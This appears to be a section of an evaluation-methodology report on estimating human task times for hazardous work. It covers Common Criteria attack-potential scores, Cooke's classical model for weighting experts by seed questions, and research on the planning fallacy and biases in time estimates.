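Product security evaluators have long estimated attack times. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying IT products, evaluators award points for an attack's elapsed time and for the expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs. They add up the points to rate how capable an attacker would have to be. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft update from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate scale for smartcards. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body, shows that the smartcard method is still in use.

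| Elapsed time | General scale | Smartcards: finding the attack | Smartcards: repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to a day | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Up to a week | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Up to a month | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Up to two months | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Up to three months | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Up to four months | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Up to five months | 15 | 6 | 10 |
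| Up to six months | 17 | 6 | 10 |
| Over six months | 19 | 6 | 10 |

On the smartcard scale, evaluators may award the scores for times over four months only if they can justify them with measurements or analysis. Otherwise they award 5 and 8 points.

The smartcard scale separates the time needed to work out an attack from the time someone else would need to repeat it by following instructions. A task statement for a hazardous task should likewise specify whether the person has to find a method or already has one.

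According to Common Criteria, evaluators often estimate how long exploiting a weakness would take instead of exploiting it in full. ENISA adds that evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, and that the score should reflect the time an attacker would need, not necessarily the time the evaluators spent. The product's developer can challenge the score, and the certification body settles any disagreement. The process has no private rounds of estimation or uncertainty ranges, and the developer benefits if everyone accepts a longer time.

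The scores can't be used as task times. Under Common Criteria, evaluators are supposed to assume the worst case, which for the product's owner is presumably a fast attack, so the result is not a median. The scale is also uneven, because going from one day to one week adds one point and going from one month to two adds three. A modest error can therefore change the rating. If an attack scores 8 points on the other factors, an estimate of three weeks brings the total to 12 ("Enhanced-Basic"), while six weeks brings it to 15 ("Moderate").

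## Testing and weighting experts with tasks of known duration

Most panels give every expert's estimates equal weight, although some experts may be much better than others at judging how long work takes. Organisers can find out which ones by adding seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For task times, these are questions about tasks that someone has already timed people doing.

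The best-known way of turning the answers into weights is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke at Delft University of Technology. It weights each expert by multiplying a score for calibration by a score for how informative their answers are. Cooke and Goossens's *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* reviews its use with 45 expert panels over 17 years. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the model also supported decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

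### The calibration score

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed task, which divides the possible times into four bands. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true times should fall into the bands in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score measures how well the real proportions match:

C = P(χ²₃ > 2N·Σ s·ln(s/p))

Here N is the number of seed tasks, p is the share of true times expected in each band, and s is the share that fell into it. A band with no true times adds nothing to the sum. χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which roughly describes the mismatch due to chance alone. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected shares by at least this much.

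Suppose two experts each estimate ten seed tasks, and the true times fall as follows:

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th percentile | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.0003 |

A's shares are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.075. Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 1.5, and a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.5 about 68% of the time. B's sum is 0.954, which gives 19.1, and the variable exceeds that only about 0.03% of the time. Bad luck is not a believable explanation for half of B's tasks running past a time that B thought they had only a 5% chance of exceeding.

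A's single overrun does not lower A's score, because a 90% range should miss about one time in ten. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true times, with five on each side of the median, would score 0.55, slightly less than A.

But ten tasks make a rather coarse test. If two more of A's tasks had overrun, one from each middle band, A's score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.06. Colson and Cooke (2017) note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one seed question can change an expert's score by a factor of three or more.

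### The information score

An expert could avoid nearly all overruns by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, plus a 10% margin. For durations it makes sense to spread the background probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 2 hours counts as much as 50 to 100. The information score for a question is then:

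I = Σ p·ln(p/r)

Here p is again 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and r is the share of the background range that each of the expert's bands covers. The score rises as the expert narrows the two middle bands. The analyst averages the score over the seed questions.

Suppose the background range for a task is 1 to 256 hours, which is eight doublings. A answers 4, 16 and 64 hours, so each of A's bands covers two doublings, every r is 0.25, and I is 0.37. B answers 4, 8 and 16 hours, so B's bands cover two, one, one and four doublings, and I is 0.96. On this measure B is 2.6 times as informative as A.

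### The cut-off and the weights

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, unless C is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, combines the remaining experts' answers each time, and scores each combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off that gives the best-scoring combination.

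If A and B had the same information scores on all ten tasks as on the one above, the products of their calibration and information scores would be 0.25 and 0.00025. A would get 99.9% of the weight, and any cut-off above 0.0003 would give A all of it. B's narrower ranges hardly help, because calibration scores differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually by factors of two or three.

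Weighting experts by their performance on tasks of known duration can change the combined estimate a great deal. Suppose that for a step nobody can time, expert A gives a median of 60 hours with a 90% range of 20 to 180, and expert B gives a median of 20 hours with a 90% range of 10 to 40. If both distributions are log-normal and the organisers mix them equally, the combined median is about 31 hours. If the performance weights put all the weight on A, the median is 60 hours.

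The weights described so far are global, so each expert has the same weight on every question. Analysts more often use item weights, which replace the expert's average information score with their score on each question. An expert who gives a very wide range for an unfamiliar task then loses influence on that task only. Item weights did better than global weights in 58% of the studies that Colson and Cooke analysed.

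The model penalises poor calibration heavily. In the 33 studies those data came from, the best expert in a panel typically had a calibration score 890,000 times that of the worst. In 12 of them, the item-weighted combination had exactly the same scores as the best expert, which suggests that the cut-off had removed everyone else. Organisers who recruited ten people for their varied experience may not want to rely on only one. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke mentions that some practitioners, notably Willy Aspinall, set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice.

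The model also weights answers without adjusting them. Colson and Cooke prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration" because engineers tend to assume that calibrating an expert means correcting the numbers. If B's times were always a third of the true ones, B would know exactly which tasks take longer than others, but the model would not use that knowledge. If everyone on the panel underestimates, the best the model can do is give the most weight to whoever underestimates least.

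### Whether the weights help on new questions

Performance weights are almost bound to score well on the seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, from 2006 to March 2015, had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights on those same questions in all but one study, and their combined score (C × I for the combination) was typically 3.4 times as high.

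A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the combination on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights and averaged the results over every possible split. Ten questions, for example, can be split into eight and two in 45 ways. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

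Even that advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke think the loss is small, since calibration scores within one panel commonly vary by a factor of 10,000. They have a point, but an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid ranges that miss the true value has some reason to prefer equal weights.

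Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, ran a larger test that used every possible split of the seed questions instead of only the 80% ones. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights won in 45 of the 62 studies in that test and, on the same measure, in 23 of their own 33. Excluding the overlaps and a few studies that Eggstaff and colleagues had divided into parts, the combined total is 54 wins out of 73.

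Eggstaff and colleagues also found that the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. This matters for task times because many users will look only at the median. The predictions reuse the same few hundred experts and questions in different combinations, though, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. An earlier experiment that Cooke describes found no significant difference between the two kinds of median.

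#### Clemen's criticism

*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) tested whether performance weights keep their advantage over equal weights on new questions. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. At least 9 would be expected by chance about 21% of the time.

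Cooke checked half of these numbers and agreed with them, but argued that the method is biased. When an analyst removes a question, weight shifts from the experts who answered it well to those who answered it badly, so the combination is always worst at the question it has to predict.

Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weight, and the combined probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the missing head also gets 0.32. Over ten tosses, the test makes the combination look about a hundred times worse than it is. The example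 uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model does, but the bias seems real.

Cooke's own test avoided this problem by dividing the seed questions in half. In 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions, each half supplied weights for predicting the other, and performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this result at 0.0012 if the methods were equally good. This calculation treats the two comparisons from each panel as independent, although the same people answered both halves. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine panels, lost both in two and won one of the two in the other two. Leaving out the two split panels, the probability of at least nine wins out of eleven is about 3% if the methods were equally good, which is still evidence for the weights but much weaker.

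Colson and Cooke also review two later tests by Lin and Cheng. Performance weights did significantly better in the first, which used 28 studies, but not in the second, which used 40. Colson and Cooke point out that the software behind those tests gave different scores from Cooke's own program. The code from Eggstaff and colleagues had minor errors, which Colson and Cooke corrected before using it. Cooke invented the model and took part in much of the work defending it.

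Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly on each question. The calibration score depends only on how many true values fall into each band, so an expert could in principle give nine ranges that are too wide and one absurd range that is sure to miss. Cooke replies that rewarding single answers and finding a well-calibrated combination are different goals, and gives an example with two weather forecasters who each make 1,000 predictions of rain:

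- For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of the days given 15%, and so on.
- For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on days given more.

A common rule that scores each prediction separately gives the second expert the better score, even though that expert is badly calibrated. Cooke therefore rejects such rules for weighting experts. But anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would also prefer the second expert, so the example shows equally well how much useful knowledge a calibration test can miss.

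#### When equal weights are good enough

Performance weights have the largest advantage over equal weights when the panel includes a well-calibrated expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, the typical advantage on new questions was a factor of 1.54 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 otherwise. In a study labelled "San Diego", the best expert scored 0.03, and performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions the analysts used to set them.

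In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. If a third is typical, a panel of three has about a 30% chance of containing no accurate expert, and a panel of ten has about a 2% chance. Organisers who divide a hazardous task among several small groups, so that nobody sees all of it, therefore run a greater risk that a group will have no accurate expert.

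Equal weighting did better than the experts' individual scores might suggest, provided analysts mixed whole distributions. Measured on all the seed questions, the equally weighted mixture had a calibration score below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies. When analysts averaged the experts' percentiles instead, the score fell below 0.05 in 18 studies because the resulting ranges were too narrow. An organiser without good seed questions will probably gain more from combining the answers in the right way than from selecting the right experts.

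### Estimates of attack effort

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) applied the classical model to something very close to a task time. In *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, they asked security experts how long a penetration tester would need to find a previously unknown weakness in a software product. They defined 16 types of project by the presence or absence of four security measures. The experts estimated that two weeks of testing would give at least a 50% chance of finding a serious weakness in every type of project. For some types, they estimated that an "eight-to-five-week", presumably one ordinary working week, would be enough for a 95% chance. None of the four measures made a striking difference to the estimates.

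A year later, *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013) combined the judgments of 21 experts on the narrower task of finding one class of weakness in a company's web application. This time the measures seemed to matter more. The combined estimate of the time needed to find a weakness with 95% certainty rose from 7 hours with no measures in place to 53 hours with all four, which were security training for the developers, safer programming interfaces and two kinds of testing tool.

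Both studies specify the worker, the goal and the protections in place, much as a good task statement should. But 7 and 53 hours are not medians, so comparing them with METR's task times would make the tasks look far too long. If the times are log-normal with σ = 1, as in earlier examples, the medians would be about 1.4 and 10 hours. The experts were also imagining the testers of 2012 and 2013, who had no AI agents to help them.

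*Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) examined what organisers might use to choose experts if they have no seed questions. It analysed four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants in total. Calibration correlated significantly with how closely participants agreed with the rest of the group (0.41 on average), but not with experience or self-rated expertise.

A correlation of 0.41 means that agreement accounts for about a sixth of the variation in calibration, so it is a weak guide even in security. Weighting by agreement could be harmful in weapons work. If most of a panel learned about a step from the same few papers, it would give those experts more weight and a technician who has watched the step fail less.

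### Seed tasks for intrusion work

A seed task must resemble the target task, someone must have timed people doing it under known rules, and the experts must not know the result. For intrusion work, the tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite that human experts have been timed doing should alone supply more than 30 candidates.

The seed questions must ask for the same quantity as the target question. If organisers used Cybench's first-solve times as the answers to questions about a typical professional, a perfectly calibrated expert would appear to overestimate every task time. Organisers could instead ask how long the fastest of a thousand teams would take, but an expert who answers that well might not answer the target question well.

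Even when a timing is well run, the median of four baseliners' times may be far from the median for all such people, but the classical model treats it as exact. If σ is 1, the geometric mean of four times has a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. A perfectly calibrated expert whose 90% range runs from half the best guess to double it would then miss the recorded figure 29% of the time instead of 10%. The simplest remedy is to ask about the recorded figure: "Four people with this background completed the task. What was the geometric mean of their times?" A good expert will answer that question with a wider range.

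Many competitions also publish their results and write-ups, so the answers may not be secret. An expert who has seen a write-up, or who looks one up with an AI assistant during a remote session, will score very well even if they are bad at estimating. New or unpublished timings are safer, and organisers can ask experts after the session which tasks they recognised.

Intrusion work has few long seed tasks, so organisers who want an estimate for a three-week operation will have to test their experts on tasks that take minutes or hours.

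### Seed tasks for weapons work

Almost no timed replicas of weapons work exist, so the seed tasks must come from harmless laboratory and engineering work, such as the yeast-growing and fault-finding tasks suggested earlier. Past studies help little because the Nth Country Experiment supplies only one total time, which anyone can look up, and the trial with novices in a real laboratory has no working times for single tasks. Organisers could build seed questions from similar unpublished trials, such as "What percentage of participants finished within eight weeks?", but these would test judgments of difficulty more than of time.

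Timing new seed tasks takes a lot of skilled work before any expert can be tested. If half of all attempts fail, timing ten tasks of about ten hours each, with four successes per task, takes about 800 hours. Organisers can get more use from these timings by asking experts to estimate an analogue task before revealing its measured time. The task then serves first as a seed and later as a reference point.

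The choice of seeds can also reveal the outline of a weapons project if ten harmless tasks match its steps too closely. The organisers may therefore have to add unrelated tasks or accept a looser match.

A looser match makes the scores harder to interpret. Cooke and Goossens say seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the tests of performance weights all used some seed questions to predict others in the same study. The tests therefore show that an expert who judges one set of questions well tends to judge similar questions well, but they don't support weighting someone's judgment of a weapons step by how well they judged yeast experiments.

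The skill may not carry over, for two reasons. First, a microbiologist may be well calibrated on harmless tasks because they have done hundreds of them and seen how long each took. They have no such record for a step they know only from reading, and may not notice the difference. Second, the seed tasks leave out much of what could slow weapons work, such as having no teacher, hiding purchases or learning only at the end that something failed, so an expert could ignore all of these and still get a perfect score.

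The weights might even favour the wrong person. Suppose a panel has a young laboratory scientist and a retired weapons scientist who hasn't worked at a bench for twenty years. The retired scientist may underestimate how long modern students need for routine experiments, so that three of ten seed tasks overrun. If both experts' answers were equally informative, the scores from the earlier example would give the retired scientist 8% of the weight and the laboratory scientist 92%. A cut-off of 0.1 would reduce the 8% to zero, even though the retired scientist may be the only person on the panel who has done the work being estimated.

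Organisers can partly test whether weights carry over from one kind of work to another using only harmless tasks. They could give one panel ten seed tasks on growing organisms and ten on assembling equipment, set the weights with one group of tasks, and check whether those weights give more accurate estimates than equal weights on the other group. The same test would work with short and long tasks, or with organisms the experts have and haven't handled. If the weights don't carry over between two kinds of harmless work, there is little reason to trust them for weapons work. Success would be mildly encouraging, though it wouldn't test anyone's judgment of the difficulties that only weapons work has.

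For intrusion work, performance weights seem worth using when organisers have at least ten close and unpublished seed tasks. Colson and Cooke suggest checking each study separately and using equal weights if performance weights do no better on held-out questions. For weapons work, equal weights look like the safer default. Organisers can still use the seed tasks to identify an expert like B, whom they should question before the second round. Evaluators can also use them to calculate a performance-weighted estimate and publish it beside the equally weighted one, so that readers see both when they differ as much as 60 and 31 hours.

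## What research on planning shows about errors in time estimates

Weighting experts by their past performance helps little if everyone on the panel errs in the same direction. This is a known risk because people planning their own work usually expect to finish sooner than they do. If experts on hazardous tasks make the same mistake, they will underestimate how long a dangerous project takes.

The size of the error is easiest to express as a bias factor, which is the measured time divided by the estimated time. A factor of 2 means the task took twice as long as estimated, and a factor below 1 means the estimate was too long.

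### The planning fallacy

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. They distinguished the inside view, in which a person forecasts by working out the steps of the particular task, from the outside view, in which the person asks how long similar tasks took. The fallacy arises because people planning their own work mostly take the inside view, and their plans seldom include the things that will go wrong.

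The best-known evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three forecasts of when they would submit it.

| Forecast | Average predicted days | Average actual days | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
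| Best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |

The bias factor for the best estimates was about 1.6. The students overran even their worst-case forecasts by a week on average, although chance could explain that gap. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger. Still, students who expected to take longer than others usually did (the correlation was 0.77).

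In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about how the work would proceed, 7% about past experience and 3% about what might go wrong. The students were 84% sure they would finish by the time they predicted, but 44% did.

All these forecasts were of finishing dates, which can be very different from working time. In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues set a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students with a one-week deadline finished it after 4.3 days on average, and students with a two-week deadline after 9.1 days. The amount of work was the same, so nearly all the difference came from when students did it. A task time includes only the hour of work, so the thesis study doesn't justify multiplying an estimated task time by 1.6.

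### Estimating someone else's task

An expert who estimates how long a step in a weapons project would take does so as an observer, not as someone planning to do it. Buehler and colleagues tested whether observers predict differently by asking 123 other students to predict when particular participants would finish the computer assignment. Each observer saw the participant's own prediction, along with their plans, past record or both. The participants had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, so they overestimated by more than the participants had underestimated.

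Of the observers who saw only the plans, 59% mentioned possible obstacles, compared with 10% of the participants. Observers who saw the past record often relied on it and were misled, because the participants finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did.

If experts on hazardous tasks behave like these observers, correcting their estimates for the planning fallacy will make the estimates less accurate. Multiplying the observers' 8.5 days by the thesis students' factor of 1.6 gives about 14 days, twice the actual time.

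But observers aren't reliably pessimistic either. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) reviewed five earlier studies that compared actors with observers. The two that found observers less optimistic had asked when someone would finish, often with a deadline in view. The other three concerned the time needed for a task and found no difference in bias, although in one of them software professionals who were going to work on a project predicted the time more accurately than outsiders did.

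Roy and colleagues then seated students in pairs and flipped a coin to decide who would do a task and who would watch. In half the pairs, the task was to count out 250 sheets of paper, which took a median of 6.8 minutes; the median estimate was 5. In the other half, it was to look for spelling mistakes in a short story, which took 3.8 minutes; the median estimate was 4.1. Whether they did the task or watched, students tended to underestimate the time for counting and overestimate the time for the spelling check.

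Outsiders can even be more optimistic than the people doing the task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which teams built a Lego model. The teams predicted their members' total working time, and so did students from another university.

| Team size | Actual total time | Bias factor of the team's estimate | Bias factor of the outsiders' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 36 minutes | 1.55 | 1.45 |
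| Four people | 53 minutes | 1.75 | 2.4 |

The outsiders thought that four people would need less total labour than two. They considered the benefits of cooperation but neglected the time people spend coordinating. An expert who pictures a four-person group developing a weapon could make the same mistake.

Familiarity with a task also affects whether people overestimate or underestimate how long it will take. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that the tendency to underestimate disappears when a task is new to the person. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which piano players' estimates were 48% too long for pieces they had recently learned, 11% too long for pieces they knew well and 19% too short for pieces they knew extremely well. Beginners and advanced players showed the same pattern.

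People may therefore overestimate how long hazardous tasks take, although the name "planning fallacy" suggests underestimation. Nearly everyone on a weapons panel will find the step unfamiliar, which could make their estimates too long. They will also know the ordinary laboratory techniques very well, and experts tend to underestimate how long beginners take, which could make the estimates too short. These experiments used tasks lasting minutes, so they can't show which effect would be larger over weeks of laboratory work.

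### Overruns in professional work

Software development offers better evidence on long tasks because companies record both estimated and actual effort. Jørgensen reports in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* that expert judgment is the most common way to estimate software projects. The records therefore mostly show how accurate people's judgment is, rather than how accurate formulas are.

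The consultancy Standish Group reported an average cost overrun of 89%. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, found much lower averages of 30% to 40% in other surveys. The review also found that 60% to 80% of projects exceeded their estimates of effort, schedule or both.

*From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012), the most comprehensive review, covered both laboratory studies and professional work. According to the summary in Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's later book, estimates typically missed the actual time by 20% to 30%, but across all the tasks and projects they were about as likely to be too long as too short. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or too long. The expected optimism appeared only in projects of at least 100 working hours, which had a median overrun of about 20%. This is a bias factor of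 1.2, much less than the thesis students' 1.6.

Some of this overrun could arise without misjudgment. Suppose estimators know exactly how likely each possible duration is, and the durations are log-normal with σ = 0.45. If the estimators always report the most likely time, as many developers say they do, 67% of projects will exceed their estimates and the average project will take 36% longer than estimated. Both figures fall within the ranges in the surveys. Experts who answer a clear question about the median would avoid this kind of overrun.

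The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate is compared with the outcome. A Norwegian study of 31 large road projects found an average cost overrun of 0% against the budgets set when construction began, with a worst case of 37%. The average overrun was 53%, and the worst 137%, against the earlier estimates that parliament had used when it decided to build. Although the study measured costs rather than time, it shows that professionals can estimate large projects without bias once they have planned the work in detail. Experts who estimate a hazardous task knowing only its goal are closer to the officials who made the early forecasts, though they don't have the same incentive to estimate low to get a project approved.

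Professional records may also make estimators look better than they are, because people adjust their work to fit the estimate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that gave project leaders a bonus for accurate predictions. Accuracy improved greatly the next year, but productivity fell, because the leaders had raised their estimates and then spent the spare time on extra testing, training and documentation. When an estimate is too low, a team can instead leave out features or accept more faults. Someone attempting a hazardous task doesn't know the panel's estimate and so won't adjust the work to match it. A panel whose judgment was as good as the software professionals' could therefore miss by more than 20% to 30%.

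### Short tasks and long tasks

The contrast between small and large software projects resembles Vierordt's law, a psychological finding from 1868 that people looking back overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that the law applies to predictions too. Among tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate the longer ones.

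Whether a task counts as short or long depends on the other tasks in the set. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for what they thought was the same time. When the intervals ran from 494 to 847 milliseconds, people held the key too briefly for the longest one. A week later, the intervals ran from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and people held the key too long for the 847-millisecond interval, which was now the shortest. Their answers drifted towards the middle of each range.

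The same drift could affect a panel. If a session covers steps that take from 2 to 200 hours, the experts may overestimate the shortest steps and underestimate the longest. If the 200-hour step were moved into a session with 1,000-hour steps, they might overestimate it instead. In evaluators' task sets, estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, so the drift would make those estimates too low.

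The tendency to underestimate larger tasks more is easy to exaggerate, because some of the evidence for it is a statistical illusion. Suppose ten people each estimate 100 hours for the same job. Some have bad luck and take 130 hours, and others take 80. An analyst who sorts the jobs by actual time will conclude that large jobs overrun and small ones finish early, although all the jobs were the same size. Sorting by estimated time creates the opposite illusion. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a comparison of 13 studies. All seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that larger tasks were underestimated more, while those that measured it by the estimate or budget found little or no such effect.

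Experiments in which the researcher sets the task size avoid the problem and do find the drift, but only for very small tasks. Nobody knows how much of the overrun on large projects it explains. The drift may not be a fault, because an expert who is very unsure about a step will be more accurate on average by staying close to the usual time for similar work.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The evidence on uncertainty is much more consistent, and it shows that people nearly always overestimate how much they know. In one study, students gave a minimum and a maximum time for finishing a programming assignment, and were 99% sure of each limit. Only 2% of the actual times should have fallen outside those limits, but 43% did.

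Estimating in groups helps, but not enough. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software professionals for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the actual time a development project took. Only 10% of the individual ranges did, compared with 40% of the ranges that teams agreed on. Everyone was judging the same project, so one unlucky outcome could account for much of the failure. The improvement is still encouraging, because members who had given longer estimates and wider ranges seemed to have more influence on their teams.

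The ranges are narrow partly because people attach little meaning to the percentage they are asked for. When researchers asked different groups for 50%, 75%, 90% and 99% ranges, all the groups gave ranges of about the same width. In software work, the range between people's minimum and maximum estimates tends to contain the actual time in 50% to 70% of cases. If a panel's 90% ranges contain the actual time in only 60% of cases, an expert who gives a median of 20 hours and a range of 10 to 40 should have given about 5 to 78, assuming a log-normal distribution.

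Social pressure also encourages experts to give narrow ranges. In another study, software managers read about two developers who had both given 90% ranges. One gave wide ranges that were right 80% of the time, and the other gave narrow ranges that were right 60% of the time. Most managers preferred the narrow ranges and thought the developer who gave them was more skilled. An expert on weapons work also has a reputation to protect, and a range of 5 to 500 hours looks like an admission of ignorance even when it is honest.

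Feedback improves time ranges slowly. When software professionals learned the actual time after each of 30 estimates, their 90% ranges contained the actual time for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. Experts on weapons steps never get this feedback, so their ranges will probably stay as narrow as beginners' ranges.

An outsider can sometimes judge the uncertainty of a time estimate better than the person who made it, but only with the right information. Developers who estimated and then carried out five tasks were strongly overconfident throughout. Other developers, who saw how far one colleague's first three estimates had missed, judged the uncertainty of that colleague's remaining estimates very accurately. Outsiders can't be given this information for a hazardous step, because there is no record of earlier errors.

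### Anchors and wording

Experts' estimates can also shift a long way in response to numbers that should not affect them. In an experiment described by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, software professionals estimated the same job after hearing what the customer expected. The researchers told them to ignore the customer's figure.

| Customer's expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None given | 160 hours |
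| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

The absurd figure of 4 hours had a larger effect than the more plausible 40. Professionals in similar studies have said that the customer's figure influenced them only slightly or not at all. A field experiment in which researchers paid software companies for their estimates found somewhat weaker effects.

Published figures can act as anchors even if the organisers never mention them. Anyone who follows AI evaluation may already have seen AISI's estimate of 20 hours for its simulated attack, and many biologists will have read how many years the Soviet weapons programme took. An expert's own previous answer can also act as an anchor. Software professionals gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized job after estimating a large one, and 95 hours for the same job after estimating a small one. Organisers can't remove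 that influence, but they can vary the order of the questions between experts so that it doesn't shift the whole panel's estimates in the same direction.

Time estimates also depend on the unit people answer in. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an experiment in which 74 software professionals estimated two jobs. Half the participants answered in working hours and half in working days, which the researchers converted to hours using each person's own figure for the length of a working day. The estimates for the smaller job came to 45 hours when people answered in hours and 88 when they answered in days. For the larger job, they came to 224 and 335. If half a panel answers in hours and half in days, some of the apparent disagreement about the work will come from the difference in units.

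People give more optimistic estimates when asked how much they could do in a fixed time than when asked how long a task would take. IT professionals with 20 hours for a software project thought they would complete about 20% of it, and those with 100 hours thought they would complete about 50%. The first answer implies 100 hours for the whole project and the second implies 200. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, suggest this is a kind of anchoring.

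The effect doesn't depend on people wanting to look fast. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes it in 94 IT professionals judging a hypothetical developer. It could therefore distort answers to "How far would a biology graduate get in a weekend?", which may seem natural to ask about a threat, so "How many hours would it take?" is a safer question.

### Splitting a task into parts

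Organisers may divide a hazardous task among experts for security, and many estimators divide tasks hoping for more accurate estimates. Listing the parts usually makes the estimate longer. People who had to format a document predicted it would take about 8.5 minutes when they considered the task as a whole, and about 13 minutes when they were reminded of its parts, such as italics and special characters. Estimates were 10% too low on average for software projects that used checklists, and 38% too low for projects that did not.

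Longer estimates are more accurate only if the original ones were too short. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe two experiments with office work in which people estimated some tasks together and others one by one.

| | Estimates for several tasks together | Sum of separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2% and 5% too long | 9% and 10% too long |
| Second experiment | 13% and 26% too short | 0% and 8% too short |

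Splitting a task into parts raised the time estimates in both experiments, which made them less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. In a study of software tasks, splitting also raised the estimates and made them less accurate.

Splitting a task into parts can also lower the estimate if people forget some of them. Detailed plans can give people an illusion of control, so they imagine each step going as planned, without interruptions. Experts with practical experience may still benefit from going through the stages, as the former weapons scientists did. Someone who knows a step only from reading may list just the stages in the literature and trust the total too much.

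To decide whether to split a task, organisers would therefore need to know whether estimates tend to be too short or too long, which is uncertain for hazardous work. If the estimates for the parts add up to much more than an estimate for the whole, organisers can't assume that the larger figure is more accurate.

### Which causes carry over

Whether a panel on weapons work will make the same errors depends on what causes them. The most obvious candidate is the inside view. People can imagine someone else's task going smoothly as easily as their own, and asking them how many stages the work has encourages them to do so. When researchers asked people for a realistic time and then for a time with no unexpected problems, a quarter gave the same answer twice and most of the others changed theirs very little, which suggests their "realistic" times were already close to a best case.

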